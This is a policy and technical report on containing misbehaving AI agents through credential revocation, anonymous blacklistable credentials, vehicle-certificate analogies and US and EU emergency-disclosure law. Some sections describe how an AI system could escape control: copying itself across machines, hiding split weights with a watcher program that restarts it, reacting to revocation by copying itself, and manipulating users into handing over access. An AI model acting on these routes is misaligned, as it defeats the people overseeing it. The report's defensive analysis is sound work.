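Revocation does almost nothing about an agent that uses stolen human accounts. The agent looks like a customer logging in, so each service has no agent credential to check and no reason to apply its rules for agents. To stop the agent, a service has to lock the account, which also locks out the owner, and every other service has to find its own stolen accounts. Stopping the model or the machine would be far more effective, if anyone could trace the logins back to it. Tokens that require a signature from the owner's private key would make theft harder. They wouldn't help if the owner willingly handed over access, and Stix and colleagues warn that future systems may manipulate poorly informed users into doing so.

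Chan and colleagues mention proof of personhood, which shows that an account belongs to a unique human without revealing who. A service could require it from everyone who doesn't present an agent credential. But a person could pass the check and then let an agent take over the session, and the requirement would burden millions of people who have never run an agent.

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, no model provider can stop serving it, and the developer can't recall the downloaded copies. If the user rents machines, the cloud company can close the account. If the model runs on the user's own computer, only the user can easily stop it, though an internet provider could cut the connection. If the user never obtained a credential for the agent, there is nothing to revoke, and services can keep the agent out only through their general policy on agents without credentials.

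The hardest case is a system that copies itself from machine to machine. Blycha and colleagues cite research that Anthropic published in October 2026, which found that AI models may be able to do this without access to a data centre. If the copies take the original's private key with them, they all share one identity, and a single revocation covers every copy that presents it. If the key is tied to the original hardware, the copies have no valid credential. Either way the copies keep running, because losing access to websites doesn't cut off their computers or electricity.

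A partial shutdown delays such a system only briefly. If the copies double every hour and a shutdown destroys 90% of them, the rest will grow back to the original number in about 3 hours and 20 minutes. If it destroys 99%, regrowth takes about 6 hours and 40 minutes.

Copies may also hide. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that splits its weights among many consumer devices and leaves a small program running to monitor the news and restart the system when reports suggest the emergency is over. That program would need access to the devices, but it might never contact a service that checks agent credentials.

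Credentials could still slow the spread if cloud companies acted as relying services and refused to rent machines to agents without credentials. The system would then have to break into computers or find a person to rent them on its behalf. That would make each new copy harder to create and give defenders more chances to notice, but it wouldn't remove existing copies.

### Refusing agents without credentials, or slowing them down

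In most of these cases, the outcome depends on how services treat an agent with no valid credential. An agent whose credential has been revoked can stop presenting it. The service can then refuse the agent or, as Chan and colleagues prefer, keep admitting it at a limited rate.

For harm that depends on volume, the difference is easy to estimate. Let *c* be the share of an agent's actions that take place at services that check credentials and recognise it as an agent. Let *l* be the share of its normal rate that those services allow without a credential. After revocation, the agent continues at

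(1 − *c*) + *c* × *l*

of its previous rate. With refusal, *l* is zero.

| Share of actions at services that check | Rate left if services allow 10% | Rate left if services refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 73% | 70% |
| 60% | 46% | 40% |
| 90% | 19% | 10% |

While few services check credentials, refusing agents prevents little more than strictly limiting them. Getting more services to check would prevent much more, and more of them might agree to a limit because they would lose fewer customers. Refusal becomes clearly better once nearly all services check. These figures assume the agent doesn't move its blocked activity to services that don't check. If it does, both policies prevent less.

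When a single request can do the harm, for example by emptying an account, a limit helps only if the service also holds that request long enough for someone to check it.

Limits are also easy to evade if they apply to each agent separately. An attacker with ten agents, each limited to 10% of the normal rate, can do as much as with one unrestricted agent. The service could instead cap the total for all agents without credentials, but then honest users share the cap with the attacker. Suppose a service accepts 1,000 such requests a minute and honest agents send 800. If an attacker adds 7,200 and the service admits requests at random, only about 100 of the honest requests will get through each minute. Honest agents that keep their access may therefore get little use from it during an attack.

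Refusing agents without a recognised ID burdens people who run their own agents most, perhaps for privacy or to save money. With no deployer to arrange an ID, they have to find an issuer, possibly pay it and prove who they are, and accept that it can cut them off. Large services may not recognise a small issuer that serves hobbyists. Companies that sell hosted agents would face none of this, so a strict rule would push people towards them.

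The best policy is probably to let agents without credentials read and search, limit how often they can post and send messages, and refuse their requests for payments, deletions and new accounts. A service could let the agent's owner confirm each of those riskier actions personally, so that the owner isn't shut out too. This would protect the functions where a single request can do damage, but it would somewhat inconvenience people who run their own agents. It wouldn't stop an agent that passes as a human.

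Services can also reward agents for presenting credentials. Chan and colleagues suggest letting agents with an ID skip CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. This incentive may not last, because more capable agents can solve the puzzles. They also point to HTTPS, the encrypted connection that websites now use as standard. It spread gradually without a central authority enforcing it, as people learned of its security benefits and as browsers, search engines and other organisations campaigned for it. Agent credentials might spread in the same way, though website owners could adopt HTTPS without first agreeing on an issuer, as they may have to for agent credentials.

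### Accidents and adversaries

Gruetzemacher offers a framework for deciding when measures like revocation are enough. It deals with catastrophic loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Most incidents that revocation could contain are much milder. The malfunctioning recommendation agent would count only as what Stix and colleagues call a deviation, an event that causes some harm but is relatively easy to contain. But the framework's main distinction also applies to small incidents.

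In an *accidental* loss of control, no system is trying to escape. For example, agents may react to one another faster than people can follow, as trading programs do in a market crash. For these cases, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit breakers, which are preset automatic measures that break the connections between systems and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range.

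In an *adversarial* loss of control, an AI system intentionally works against the people trying to contain it. For this case, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures, each approved at a higher level than the last. Responders keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone, because lifting it too early would put them back where they started.

Gruetzemacher also divides incidents into three classes by how much infrastructure the response has to disrupt. The last column of the table is this report's judgement of what revocation could contribute to each.

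| Class | Response to an accident | Response to an adversary | Possible role for revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no more than one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, defensive AI | Suspending a faulty agent or population automatically; much weaker against an adversary |
| 1: significant limits on infrastructure | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting up national networks | Cutting off computing power and networks, with international help | Telling healthy agents from faulty ones, so that some can keep working or return early |
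| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutdowns across several countries | Shutting down power and production | Very little, since many services would be offline |

Revocation is well suited to stopping Class 0 accidents. An issuer could automatically suspend an agent after, say, complaints from five unrelated services within ten minutes, and restore it after a check. Stix and colleagues expect occasional malfunctions of this kind even if AI developers learn to give their systems the right goals.

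Gruetzemacher argues that a circuit breaker should disconnect the system if the breaker is compromised. A credential system built this way would fail closed, meaning that sites would reject agents' credentials whenever the revocation system was compromised. Many shops and forums will resist this.

An adversarial system can respond to a revocation. In July, one of OpenAI's agents warned the others about a token that had stopped working. A capable agent can tell from a refused request that somebody has noticed it, and while it is still running it has time to copy itself or find another way in. Against such an agent, responders should stop the computation before revoking credentials if they can, or do both at once. With a simple fault, the order hardly matters, and it makes sense to use whichever measure is faster.

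People often won't know at first which kind of incident they are facing. An agent that keeps trying to get around a block may be hostile or just persistent about its task. Revoking its credential is still reasonable when nobody can reach the machine, because waiting may do more harm than alerting the agent. But the silence that follows doesn't prove that the agent has stopped.

Credentials may also be useful after a larger shutdown. Gruetzemacher proposes that systems restart in a "safe mode" while people check that the threat is gone. An issuer could support this by giving returning agents new credentials that allow only low-risk actions, then expanding their permissions as each group passes its checks.

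### Shutting down networks and power

If a hostile system had spread around the world, responders might have to attack the infrastructure it depends on. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and power supplies, roughly in order of how much harm shutting them down would do. Responders may not know which machines the system is using, so they may have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately.

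Vermeer examined several drastic options for RAND, an American research organisation, in 2025, and Gruetzemacher discusses them:

- *A global internet shutdown.* Vermeer considers a complete one particularly difficult. Gruetzemacher thinks that a partial one could still disrupt the system, although its copies would probably persist around the world.
- *A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse*, which a nuclear explosion far above the ground would produce. It could disable electronics over a wide area, including those that hospitals and water systems need. Gruetzemacher places its effects in Class 2.
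- *AI countermeasures.* A "hunter/killer" AI would search for the hostile system and destroy it. "Digital vermin" would spread quickly through computers and compete with it for resources. Vermeer is unsure whether the vermin could compete effectively, and Gruetzemacher thinks that a hunter would probably need to be as unconstrained as its target. Both ideas are hypothetical.

Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to affect billions of people through lost medical care, food and water, and would reserve them for cases where humanity is about to lose control of its future. Leaders would need very strong evidence to make that decision, and they are unlikely to have it in time. Even a successful shutdown might leave dormant copies, and the surest way to keep them inactive would be to leave the infrastructure off or replace it.

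Revocation cannot replace these measures once a system has spread that far. Credentials could do more beforehand, by limiting what such a system could take over. Gruetzemacher recommends that hardware in autonomous machines block any command that lacks cryptographic authorisation, and that people keep physical controls for shutting down energy systems quickly. A robot or power station built that way would reject commands from an agent without the right key, even if nobody had yet noticed that the agent was dangerous.

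## Revoking a credential without learning who is behind it

To keep out the malfunctioning recommendation agent, a forum has to recognise its credential when the agent comes back, but it doesn't need to know who runs the agent. The issuer doesn't need to know either, because it can mark a credential as revoked without having a name on file, so containment seems possible without identifying the operator.

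Leaving out the name only partly protects people. If an agent shows every service the same identifier, the services can compare records and piece together what it did, much as cookies track people across websites. Chan and colleagues warn that a long-running agent may reveal a lot about its user's preferences, and that the times and details of its activity could be enough to identify the user. The deployer may also keep a database that matches IDs to accounts, which a hacker could steal or a government could demand. A more private credential would stop services from linking an agent's visits, but it would also make revocation much harder, because a service can't easily turn away an agent it doesn't recognise.

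### Is the credential enough?

The argument that containment needs no names has four premises:

1. Somebody can tell which credential the misbehaving agent used.
2. Refusing that credential stops the agent, at least at services that require one.
3. The principal can't simply come back with a new credential.
4. Nothing else that responders must do in the emergency depends on the principal's name.

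The first premise holds if the credential has a fixed identifier that the forum can copy into its complaint. If the credential looks different at every visit, the forum has nothing to copy. *zk-promises* (Shih, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) points out that the usual ways of revoking anonymous credentials assume the authority already knows whose key to revoke. Those methods work when a principal reports a stolen key, but not when a forum finds spam from an anonymous visitor.

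The second premise depends on how many services check credentials, which has nothing to do with names.

The third is the most doubtful. If a banned principal can get a new credential in a minute, the ban achieves little. Shih and colleagues note that bans have this weakness even without anonymity. An issuer can limit credentials to one or a few per person without knowing who holds which:

1. The applicant shows something that is hard to get in bulk. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) suggests phone numbers, email addresses or paid subscriptions. An identity document would be stricter.
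2. The issuer checks that the applicant hasn't used up this month's allowance, and records the new credential against it.
3. The applicant's software creates a random credential number and "blinds" it, which means disguising it with a second random number.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number. The applicant removes the disguise, and the signature is still valid for the original number, which the issuer has never seen.

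The issuer then has a list of people with credentials, but no record of which credential each person has. A banned principal who has used up the allowance must wait until next month.

Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier (2026), in *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture*, give a formula for the effect of such a limit. An attacker who can make *X* requests before losing a credential, and can obtain *E* credentials, can make *X* × *E* requests in total. An agent that takes 2 actions a minute and loses each credential after 10 minutes gets 20 actions per credential, or 60 a month if it is allowed three credentials a month. If the issuer instead sold unlimited credentials for $100 each, every action would cost the attacker $5. That would make spam unprofitable, but it wouldn't deter someone who empties bank accounts.

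Per-person limits work less well for agents than for people. Someone may have good reason to run dozens of agents, and a company may run thousands, so the allowance has to be generous or depend on the applicant. Attackers can also buy or borrow other people's credentials. A limit therefore makes re-entry slower and more expensive but doesn't prevent it. A stricter limit also does more harm to a principal whose credential the issuer revoked by mistake, because that principal can't start again either.

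As for the fourth premise, most emergency work can be done without knowing anyone's name. The deployer can forward a warning to the user. If all of a principal's credentials derive from one secret, the issuer can revoke them together without knowing whose they are. Recovering stolen money and prosecuting someone require a name, but they can usually wait until the agent has stopped. The argument therefore holds for most incidents, provided services can identify the offending credential and new credentials are scarce.

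### Proving something without showing it

To turn away an agent whose visits look unrelated, services can use *zero-knowledge proofs*. These let someone prove that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A small example shows how they work. All the arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The agent's secret is 7, and its public key is 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. To prove that it knows the secret behind 13:

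1. The agent picks a random number, say 4, and sends 2⁴ = 16.
2. The service replies with a random challenge, say 3.
3. The agent multiplies its secret by the challenge and adds its random number, which gives 3 × 7 + 4 = 25. Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps modulo 23, so it sends only the remainder after dividing by 11, which is 3.
4. The service checks that 2³ equals 16 × 13³. Both leave 8, so it accepts.

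The service doesn't learn the 7, because the random 4 hides it. Someone who didn't know the secret could prepare an answer to only one challenge in advance, and would probably receive a different challenge. Real systems use numbers with dozens or hundreds of digits, so nobody can find the secret by trial and error.

The same approach can prove more complicated statements. For example, an agent can prove that an issuer has signed its key without showing the key or the signature. The agent uses new random numbers for each proof, so a service can't match one proof with another.

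An **accumulator** compresses the whole set of valid credentials into one number. Suppose three credentials contain the prime numbers 3, 5 and 7. Since 3 × 5 × 7 = 105, the issuer publishes *g*¹⁰⁵, where *g* is a fixed public number and the arithmetic is modulo a huge number that only the issuer can factor. The agent whose credential contains 5 also receives a "witness", *g*²¹. Raising the witness to the power of 5 gives *g*¹⁰⁵, which shows that 5 is in the set. The agent proves in zero knowledge that it has a matching prime and witness, without revealing either.

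To revoke the credential containing 3, the issuer publishes *g*³⁵ instead. The agent with the 5 squares its old witness and divides by the new accumulator, which gives *g*⁴² / *g*³⁵ = *g*⁷. This works as a new witness because (*g*⁷)⁵ = *g*³⁵. The revoked agent would need a number whose cube is *g*³⁵, and nobody knows a practical way to find one without factoring the huge number. But the issuer has to know to remove the 3, so an accumulator alone doesn't help the forum with its anonymous spammer.

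**Blacklistable credentials** do help the forum. The best-known early scheme is BLAC. At each visit, the agent receives a fresh number and raises it to the power of its secret. With the secret 7 and modulus 23 from before, the number 3 gives 2, and 4 gives 8. The forum stores the pair (3, 2) with one post and (4, 8) with another. With realistically large numbers, it can't tell that both pairs came from the same agent.

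If the first post turns out to be spam, the forum puts (3, 2) on a blacklist. Every later visitor must prove that its secret doesn't turn 3 into 2. An agent with the secret 5 can prove this because its secret turns 3 into 13, but the spammer can't. Other services can use the same list, and *SNARKBlock* (Rosenberg, Maller and Miers, 2021) notes that such blocking works across platforms without linking a user's identities on them.

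In **verifier-local revocation**, the service does the extra work of checking whether an agent has been revoked. Each agent in a group signs its requests with its own key, but services check the signatures against one public key for the whole group, so they learn only that some member signed. In a version that Dan Boneh and Hovav Shacham described in 2004, each member also has a revocation token. Anyone who has the token can test whether a signature came from that member. The issuer revokes an agent by publishing its token, and services test each new signature against all the published tokens.

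The agent never has to update anything, but in the basic version, the published token also exposes the agent's earlier signatures to anyone who kept them. An issuer with all the tokens can trace every signature to a member, so members' identities stay private from the issuer only if it doesn't know their names.

The three methods have different costs as the number of revoked agents grows:

| Method | Agent's work per visit | Service's work per visit | After each new revocation |
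|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulator | Constant | Constant | Every remaining agent updates its witness |
| BLAC | One proof per blacklisted session | One check per blacklisted session | Each later visit needs one more proof and check |
| Verifier-local revocation | Constant | One test per revoked agent | Each later visit needs one more test |

Suppose 1,200 agents each visit a service twice a minute. With 10,000 entries on the list, BLAC or verifier-local revocation would require 24 million checks a minute.

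Later designs reduce this work. In SNARKBlock, the service's work grows with the logarithm of the list's length, so going from 1,000 entries to a million only doubles it, whereas BLAC's work would grow a thousandfold. But *ShadowBlock* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that removing one entry from a SNARKBlock list forces all users to redo their proofs, which makes it burdensome to lift a mistaken ban. ShadowBlock puts the blacklist in an accumulator, so users can keep most of an old proof when the list changes.

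Another scheme, PEREA, requires a visitor to prove only that its last *n* sessions aren't on the list. That suits people better than agents. An agent that visits twice a minute has 2,880 sessions a day, so if moderators take a day to act on a complaint, *n* must be at least 2,880 or the offending session will drop out of the check.

Shih and colleagues instead have the service keep a ticket from each action, which it can use later to post a ban or a penalty. The agent keeps its own record and must regularly check for tickets that apply to it. To get in, it proves that its record is in good standing and that it has checked recently. The service can verify the proof in less than 4 milliseconds, and the agent can prepare it in less than a second in realistic cases. In their example, "recently" means within 24 hours, so a banned agent could continue for up to a day. For containment, services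 would have to require a check every few minutes.

### How connected cars do it

*A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (Brecht, Therriault and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built to revoke cars' certificates while keeping the cars hard to track. Participating cars broadcast their position, speed and recent path up to ten times a second, so that nearby cars can warn their drivers of a collision. Each car signs its messages because drivers might switch the system off if bogus messages caused too many false warnings. If a car always used the same certificate, people with receivers in different places could follow it. An early version ran in a US field trial, and by 2018 the full design was moving into pilot projects.

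Each car gets at least 20 certificates a week and switches between them. Three years' supply comes to 3,120, so an ordinary revocation list would need thousands of entries for every revoked car. To avoid this, and to stop insiders from tracking cars, the designers divided the work:

- The *registration authority* knows which car is asking for certificates but can't read the certificates it passes on.
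- The *certificate authority* creates the certificates, but it receives the requests one at a time, shuffled with those of other cars, so it doesn't know which ones belong together.
- Two *linkage authorities* each supply part of a number, the linkage value, that goes into every certificate.
- The *misbehaviour authority* collects complaints and decides which cars to revoke.

Separate organisations must run the two linkage authorities, and neither may run the certificate authority. The linkage values work like this:

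1. Each linkage authority picks a random secret seed for the car.
2. Every week, it computes a new seed by hashing the previous one together with its own ID: *s*(week) = hash(ID, *s*(week − 1)). Anyone with one week's seed can compute all the later ones, but nobody can feasibly compute the earlier ones.
3. From the week's seed, it computes a different value for each of the 20 certificates.
4. The certificate authority combines the two authorities' values bit by bit, writing 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. For example, 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is the linkage value.

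Either part alone is useless for recognising a certificate, so neither linkage authority can track the car by itself.

Suppose several cars report bogus messages. The misbehaviour authority first needs to know whether two suspicious certificates belong to the same car. It gets their encrypted linkage parts from the certificate authority and asks one linkage authority, which can answer only yes or no. If the misbehaviour authority decides to revoke the car, the certificate authority looks up the original request. The registration authority then blocks the car from getting more certificates without telling the misbehaviour authority which car it is. Finally, each linkage authority hands over the car's seed for the current week, and the misbehaviour authority publishes both seeds.

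Every receiver can now compute the revoked car's 20 linkage values for this week and for each later week, and reject any certificate that contains one. A list of 10,000 revoked cars takes about 400 kilobytes, while listing each of their certificates at 8 bytes would take about 250 megabytes. A receiver still does work in proportion to the length of the list, but it can compute each week's values once and store them.

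The car's certificates from earlier weeks stay unlinkable, because recognising them would require earlier seeds. But the protection doesn't cover the current week. If the revocation comes on a Friday, anyone who recorded the car's messages since the start of that week can link them. If the car keeps broadcasting afterwards, anyone can follow it. The design has no way to undo a revocation, so a revoked car has to go through the initial secure set-up again.

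### From cars to agents

Each part of the vehicle system has a possible counterpart for agents:

| Vehicle system | Counterpart for agents | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Car with its keys in secure hardware | Instance with its own key | Software can be copied, and one agent can create many others |
| Initial set-up of a certified device | Check that limits credentials per principal | Anyone can start an agent without an inspection |
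| Registration authority | Deployer | The deployer can usually read everything the agent does |
| Certificate authority | Issuer | Services haven't agreed on which issuers to trust |
| Two linkage authorities | Two independent organisations | Somebody has to pay for them and keep them separate |
| Misbehaviour authority | Body that collects complaints from many services | Services have no shared definition of misbehaviour |
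| Receiving cars | Relying services | Services often know the user already, from a login or payment |

The deployer is the biggest problem. The vehicle system protects privacy by ensuring that no single organisation can both identify a car and recognise its certificates. A deployer that hosts an agent has the user's account and a log of everything the agent did, so dividing up the certificate work hides little from the deployer, though it could still hide the user from the services.

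Reports of misbehaviour by agents are also harder to judge than reports about cars. If a car misstates its position by three metres, other cars may notice, but whether an agent's forum posts are spam depends on the forum. Even for cars, Brecht and colleagues left the methods for detecting misbehaviour to later work.

The vehicle system publishes revocation lists mainly because most cars can't connect often enough to fetch new certificates. Agents are online whenever they work, so an issuer could give them anonymous certificates that last five minutes and refuse to renew them for a revoked agent. It would then need the division of roles only to find out whose renewals to refuse. If it also published seeds, it could shrink the linkable period from a week to five minutes by changing them every five minutes.

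### Anonymous credentials for agents

Companies that run websites and browsers have begun to adapt these ideas. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) starts from the problem that Cloudflare often responds to an attack by blocking all further requests from the same source. If the source is an AI company's platform, the block also shuts out honest users whose agents are doing something harmless, such as ordering a pizza.

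Cloudflare already uses Privacy Pass, a protocol in which a user collects a batch of anonymous single-use tokens and spends one per request. A website can reject a spent token, but nobody can cancel the unspent ones. Cloudflare therefore tested two newer schemes. An Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC) lets an agent derive a fixed number of unlinkable tokens from one credential. In Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a hidden balance. At each request, the agent proves that it has enough credit, and the server replies with a new credential for the updated balance. The server can cut the agent off by withholding the new credential.

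Cloudflare published timings for each step, from which the server's total for 1,000 requests follows:

| Scheme | Server time for 1,000 requests, including issuance | Data the agent sends per request | Can a service cut the agent off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy Pass tokens with blind RSA signatures | 2.73 seconds | 300 bytes | No |
| Privacy Pass tokens that only the issuer's key can check | 0.16 seconds | 96 bytes | No |
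| ARC | 0.74 seconds | 288 bytes | No |
| ACT | 1.79 seconds | 1,867 bytes | Yes, by withholding the next credential |

With 1,200 agents making 2 requests a minute each, ACT would use about 4.3 seconds of server time per minute, so the computing load is not a serious obstacle.

The timing of the decision is a bigger difficulty, because a service can withhold the next credential only while it is answering a request. If it replies normally and discovers an hour later that the request was harmful, the agent already has a new credential that the service can't recognise. Cloudflare acknowledges that attacks may become visible only over many requests. It partly addresses this by deducting more credit for suspicious requests, so that a misbehaving agent runs out sooner. BLAC and the system of Shih and colleagues can deal with late discoveries, but they require more work from the agent.

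ARC and ACT also currently require the issuer and the website to share a private key. Cloudflare can arrange this for websites that use its network, but it would be much harder for unrelated companies. Versions whose credentials anyone can check are possible but less efficient.

In May 2026, Mozilla, Cloudflare, Google's Chrome team and others began to sketch a more open system at a workshop of the W3C, which sets web standards. Mozilla calls it PACT, and Schlesinger and colleagues describe the general architecture under the name MoLE. It has two kinds of organisation:

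1. An *Anchor* already has some relationship with the user, such as a subscription, and gives the user a limited number of anonymous endorsements.
2. A *Moderator*, which controls access for one or more websites, exchanges an endorsement for a credential with a hidden state, as in ACT. It learns only that the endorsement came from some Anchor it trusts.
3. The Moderator updates the credential at each visit. It can give a well-behaved agent more access, or withhold the next credential from one that misbehaves.

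If many sites share a Moderator, an agent that loses its credential at one site loses it at all of them. This comes close to containment across platforms, but only within that Moderator's group and only for misbehaviour that someone notices in time. The Moderator won't accept a used endorsement again, so the agent can come back only if it has another. Because the Anchor is hidden, however, a new credential can't give people with strong endorsements more access than people with weak ones.

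An agent could use its user's credential or a separate kind for agents. If it uses the user's credential, the Moderator can't tell the agent from the user, so cutting off the agent also cuts off the user. Separate credentials would be much better for containment.

These proposals are at an early stage, and Mozilla says the whole system still needs rigorous privacy and security analysis. A companion draft, *MoLE Protocols* (2026), specifies two protocols for endorsements and three for credentials.

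*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) applies MoLE to automated agents. The design supports rate limits, but not audits of a particular bot's behaviour or lists of bots to refuse. Rescorla and Barnes correctly conclude that abuse controls that depend on knowing the abuser's identity are incompatible with anonymous authentication, but blacklistable credentials let a service refuse an abuser without knowing its identity. They gave up that ability on purpose, partly so that websites couldn't easily discriminate against particular bots. A system meant for emergencies would have to keep it.

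### What still gives people away

Timing can link visits that the cryptography keeps separate. If an agent has to fetch a new credential before it can answer a Moderator, the delay suggests that the next credential it presents is the one the Moderator has just issued. A malicious Moderator could slow the exchange to make the match easier. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest that agents set a time limit and not present the fresh credential if the exchange exceeds it.

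An agent's *behaviour* is harder to disguise. Checking the same three shops every morning, writing in a recognisable style and sending parcels to one address identifies the agent's user without any credential. Internet addresses and details of the agent's software can also identify the user.

*Small groups* weaken every method described here, because an anonymous agent is harder to identify when more agents could be the one acting. If a Moderator trusts a single Anchor, hiding the Anchor's name achieves nothing. The attributes that help an issuer revoke a faulty population also shrink the group. In the earlier hypothetical population of 10 million agents, showing the model version leaves 2 million candidates, adding the scaffold leaves 50,000, and adding the plugin leaves 20,000. If a service can also tell that the agent's user lives in a town with one ten-thousandth of all users, about two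 remain. An agent could prove in zero knowledge that its configuration isn't on a recall list, without revealing the configuration. But investigators need the configurations of misbehaving agents to write that list, so some agents would have to disclose theirs.

Collusion between the issuer and the service is the hardest leak to rule out. Blind signatures protect users even if the two pool their records, and MoLE aims for the same protection. A dishonest issuer can get around this by signing each user's credential with a different key, which then identifies the user. Publishing all keys in a shared log, where agents can check that everyone sees the same ones, makes this easier to detect. The vehicle system has no such protection, so the certificate authority and one linkage authority could together link all of a car's certificates.

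For a hosted agent, the deployer and the service could together identify the user without attacking the credential. The service knows when a request arrived and what it was for, and the deployer could search the agent's log for that request and match it to the user's billing details.

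## Emergency disclosure of the person behind an agent

The deployer of a hosted agent usually knows who its user is, and an issuer that limits credentials per person has a list of applicants. During an incident, police or a victim may ask the deployer or issuer for a name. A service can refuse the agent's credential without knowing the name, but some other emergency work might require it.

### When responders need a name

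The case for disclosure is clearest when someone runs an agent privately. No deployer can pause the agent, and it keeps running after an issuer revokes its credential, so the principal may be the only person who can easily switch it off. An issuer with contact details on file should first try forwarding a message, which doesn't reveal the principal's name. If nobody answers and the harm is serious, someone may have to go to the machine, and will need a name and address to find it.

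Responders may also want to find the principal's other agents. If the principal used several issuers, their records may share only a name, a phone number or a payment card. The issuers could compare these details and tell responders only which credentials match, so even this search doesn't require giving the name to the police.

When an attacker has hijacked an agent, its user needs a warning, and the deployer already knows whom to contact. An outsider needs the user's name only if the deployer doesn't respond, or if the attacker also controls the email account that receives the warnings.

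Preserving evidence seldom requires the principal's name either. Someone has to ask the deployer not to delete its logs on the usual schedule, but the request can specify the agent's identifier. Evidence on the principal's computer is harder to secure, because a dishonest principal who hears about the request may destroy it.

Identifying someone for punishment or compensation can wait. Once the agent has stopped and the logs are safe, prosecutors lose little if they learn the person's name a month later. In the scam-call example from Chan and colleagues, police may need a warrant to see the deployers' logs and identify the user. Finding the user quickly may prevent more calls if they are still going on. Otherwise, the search can follow ordinary procedure. Anyone who requests a name in an emergency should therefore have to explain how they will use it in the next few hours.

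### The United States

US law generally forbids companies that carry or store people's communications from giving the government a customer's messages or records without legal process. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code makes an exception for emergencies. The current text, which FindLaw reproduces, says a provider may disclose messages to a governmental entity if the provider believes in good faith that somebody is in "danger of death or serious physical injury" and that the emergency leaves no time to wait. A parallel clause in the US Code (2010) covers customer records, such as a name and address.

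Disclosure is voluntary, and the provider has no deadline. No court has to approve it before or afterwards. The provider may disclose if it honestly believes there is an emergency, even if the account it was given turns out to be false. The emergency doesn't have to involve a crime, so a dangerous accident can qualify.

Purely digital or financial damage almost certainly does not meet the test for emergency disclosure. An agent that empties bank accounts or deletes a company's files puts nobody in physical danger. On the known facts, the July intrusion at Hugging Face would have failed the test too. An agent that disables a hospital's computers would probably meet it. A leak of the home addresses of people hiding from violent partners might also qualify, although the provider would have to judge how likely an attack was.

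Two other clauses partly fill this gap. A provider may disclose records when necessary to protect its own rights or property, so a deployer could report a customer whose agent was attacking the deployer's own systems. It may also give customer records, but not the contents of messages, to anyone other than a governmental entity. Under this clause, a deployer could tell a company like Hugging Face which customer's agent was stealing from it, even when the deployer might need legal process to tell the FBI. The company could then give the name to the FBI. The deployer's contract, state law or European data protection law might still forbid the disclosure.

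The statute may not cover every credential issuer. Congress wrote it for companies that carry messages or store and process data for customers, and a company that only signs credentials may do neither.

Outside emergencies, investigators need a warrant or subpoena. KrebsOnSecurity (2024) reports that large companies typically comply eventually, at least in part, if the paperwork looks right. There is no standard time for this because it depends on how soon a judge or prosecutor signs and how long the company takes to respond.

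### The European Union

The European Union's e-Evidence Regulation (2023) sets up a more formal system, which the European Commission lists as applying from 18 August 2026. An authority in one member state can now send an order directly to a company's office or legal representative in another. The company must produce the data within 10 days, or within 8 hours in an emergency. According to *EU e-Evidence* (Judge-Raza, 2026), the rules also cover American companies that have many users in the EU or target customers there, wherever they store the data.

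The European Union defines an emergency as an imminent threat to a person's life, physical integrity or safety. A threat to critical infrastructure also counts if disrupting that infrastructure would endanger people in the same way, including through serious harm to basic supplies or the core functions of the state. This definition is somewhat broader than the American one, which requires a danger of death or serious injury, but it still excludes ordinary theft. For theft by an agent, police can use the 10-day procedure, because orders for identity data are available for any criminal offence.

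However, they require an offence that has already taken place. If an agent malfunctions and nobody suspects a crime, the Regulation doesn't apply, no matter how dangerous the malfunction is. National emergency powers might apply, and a provider in the United States could still disclose voluntarily.

The approval required depends on the type of data. Only a judge or court can approve an order for the contents of messages or for most traffic data (records of when, where and with whom someone communicated). A prosecutor can also approve an order for identity data. In an emergency, police can demand identity data without prior approval if they can't get approval in time and their national law would allow the same in a domestic case. They must then seek approval within 48 hours. If a judge or prosecutor refuses, the police must withdraw the order and delete the data or restrict its use.

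Many orders for traffic and content data also go to an authority in the company's own member state, which can object. In an emergency, the authority has 96 hours to object, but the company has normally handed over the data by then. Orders for identity data don't go through this second check.

The Regulation gives identity data the weakest protection because EU lawmakers considered it less sensitive. That makes sense for an email account, where the messages usually reveal more than the owner's name. But the services a pseudonymous agent visited may already be able to see much of its activity, and the main secret is the name of the person behind it. Anyone who learns that name can connect the person to everything the agent has done under that credential.

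Its list of covered companies also fits agents poorly. It includes communications services, domain-name registries and services for which storing users' data is a defining feature. A deployer that keeps its users' files and agents' memories probably qualifies, but an issuer that only signs credentials may not. Lawmakers included domain registries because their records can help identify who is behind a malicious website, and the same reasoning would justify including issuers. The list excludes financial services, although a bank may be the company most likely to know whose agent made a transfer.

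The system is still being set up. A week before its start date, most member states had not finished putting the companion directive into national law, according to ComplexDiscovery. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* (2026) reported in late September that authorities had begun issuing orders.

| Route | Condition | Time for the provider to respond | Approval before disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
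| US voluntary disclosure | Good-faith belief in danger of death or serious physical injury | No deadline; could be minutes | None |
| US warrant or subpoena | Depends on the type of data | No standard time | Depends on the document |
| EU emergency order | Imminent threat to life, physical integrity or safety, plus a criminal offence | 8 hours | Judge or prosecutor, or for identity data up to 48 hours afterwards |
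| EU ordinary order | A criminal offence; a serious or listed one for traffic and content | 10 days | Judge, or prosecutor for identity data |
| European Investigation Order | Evidence in another member state | Up to 120 days | Judge or prosecutor |
| Mutual legal assistance | Evidence in another country | About 10 months on average | Depends on the countries |

ComplexDiscovery attributes the last two times to the European Commission. Both cover the whole process of obtaining evidence through another country's authorities, so the new orders are a large improvement for criminal investigations.

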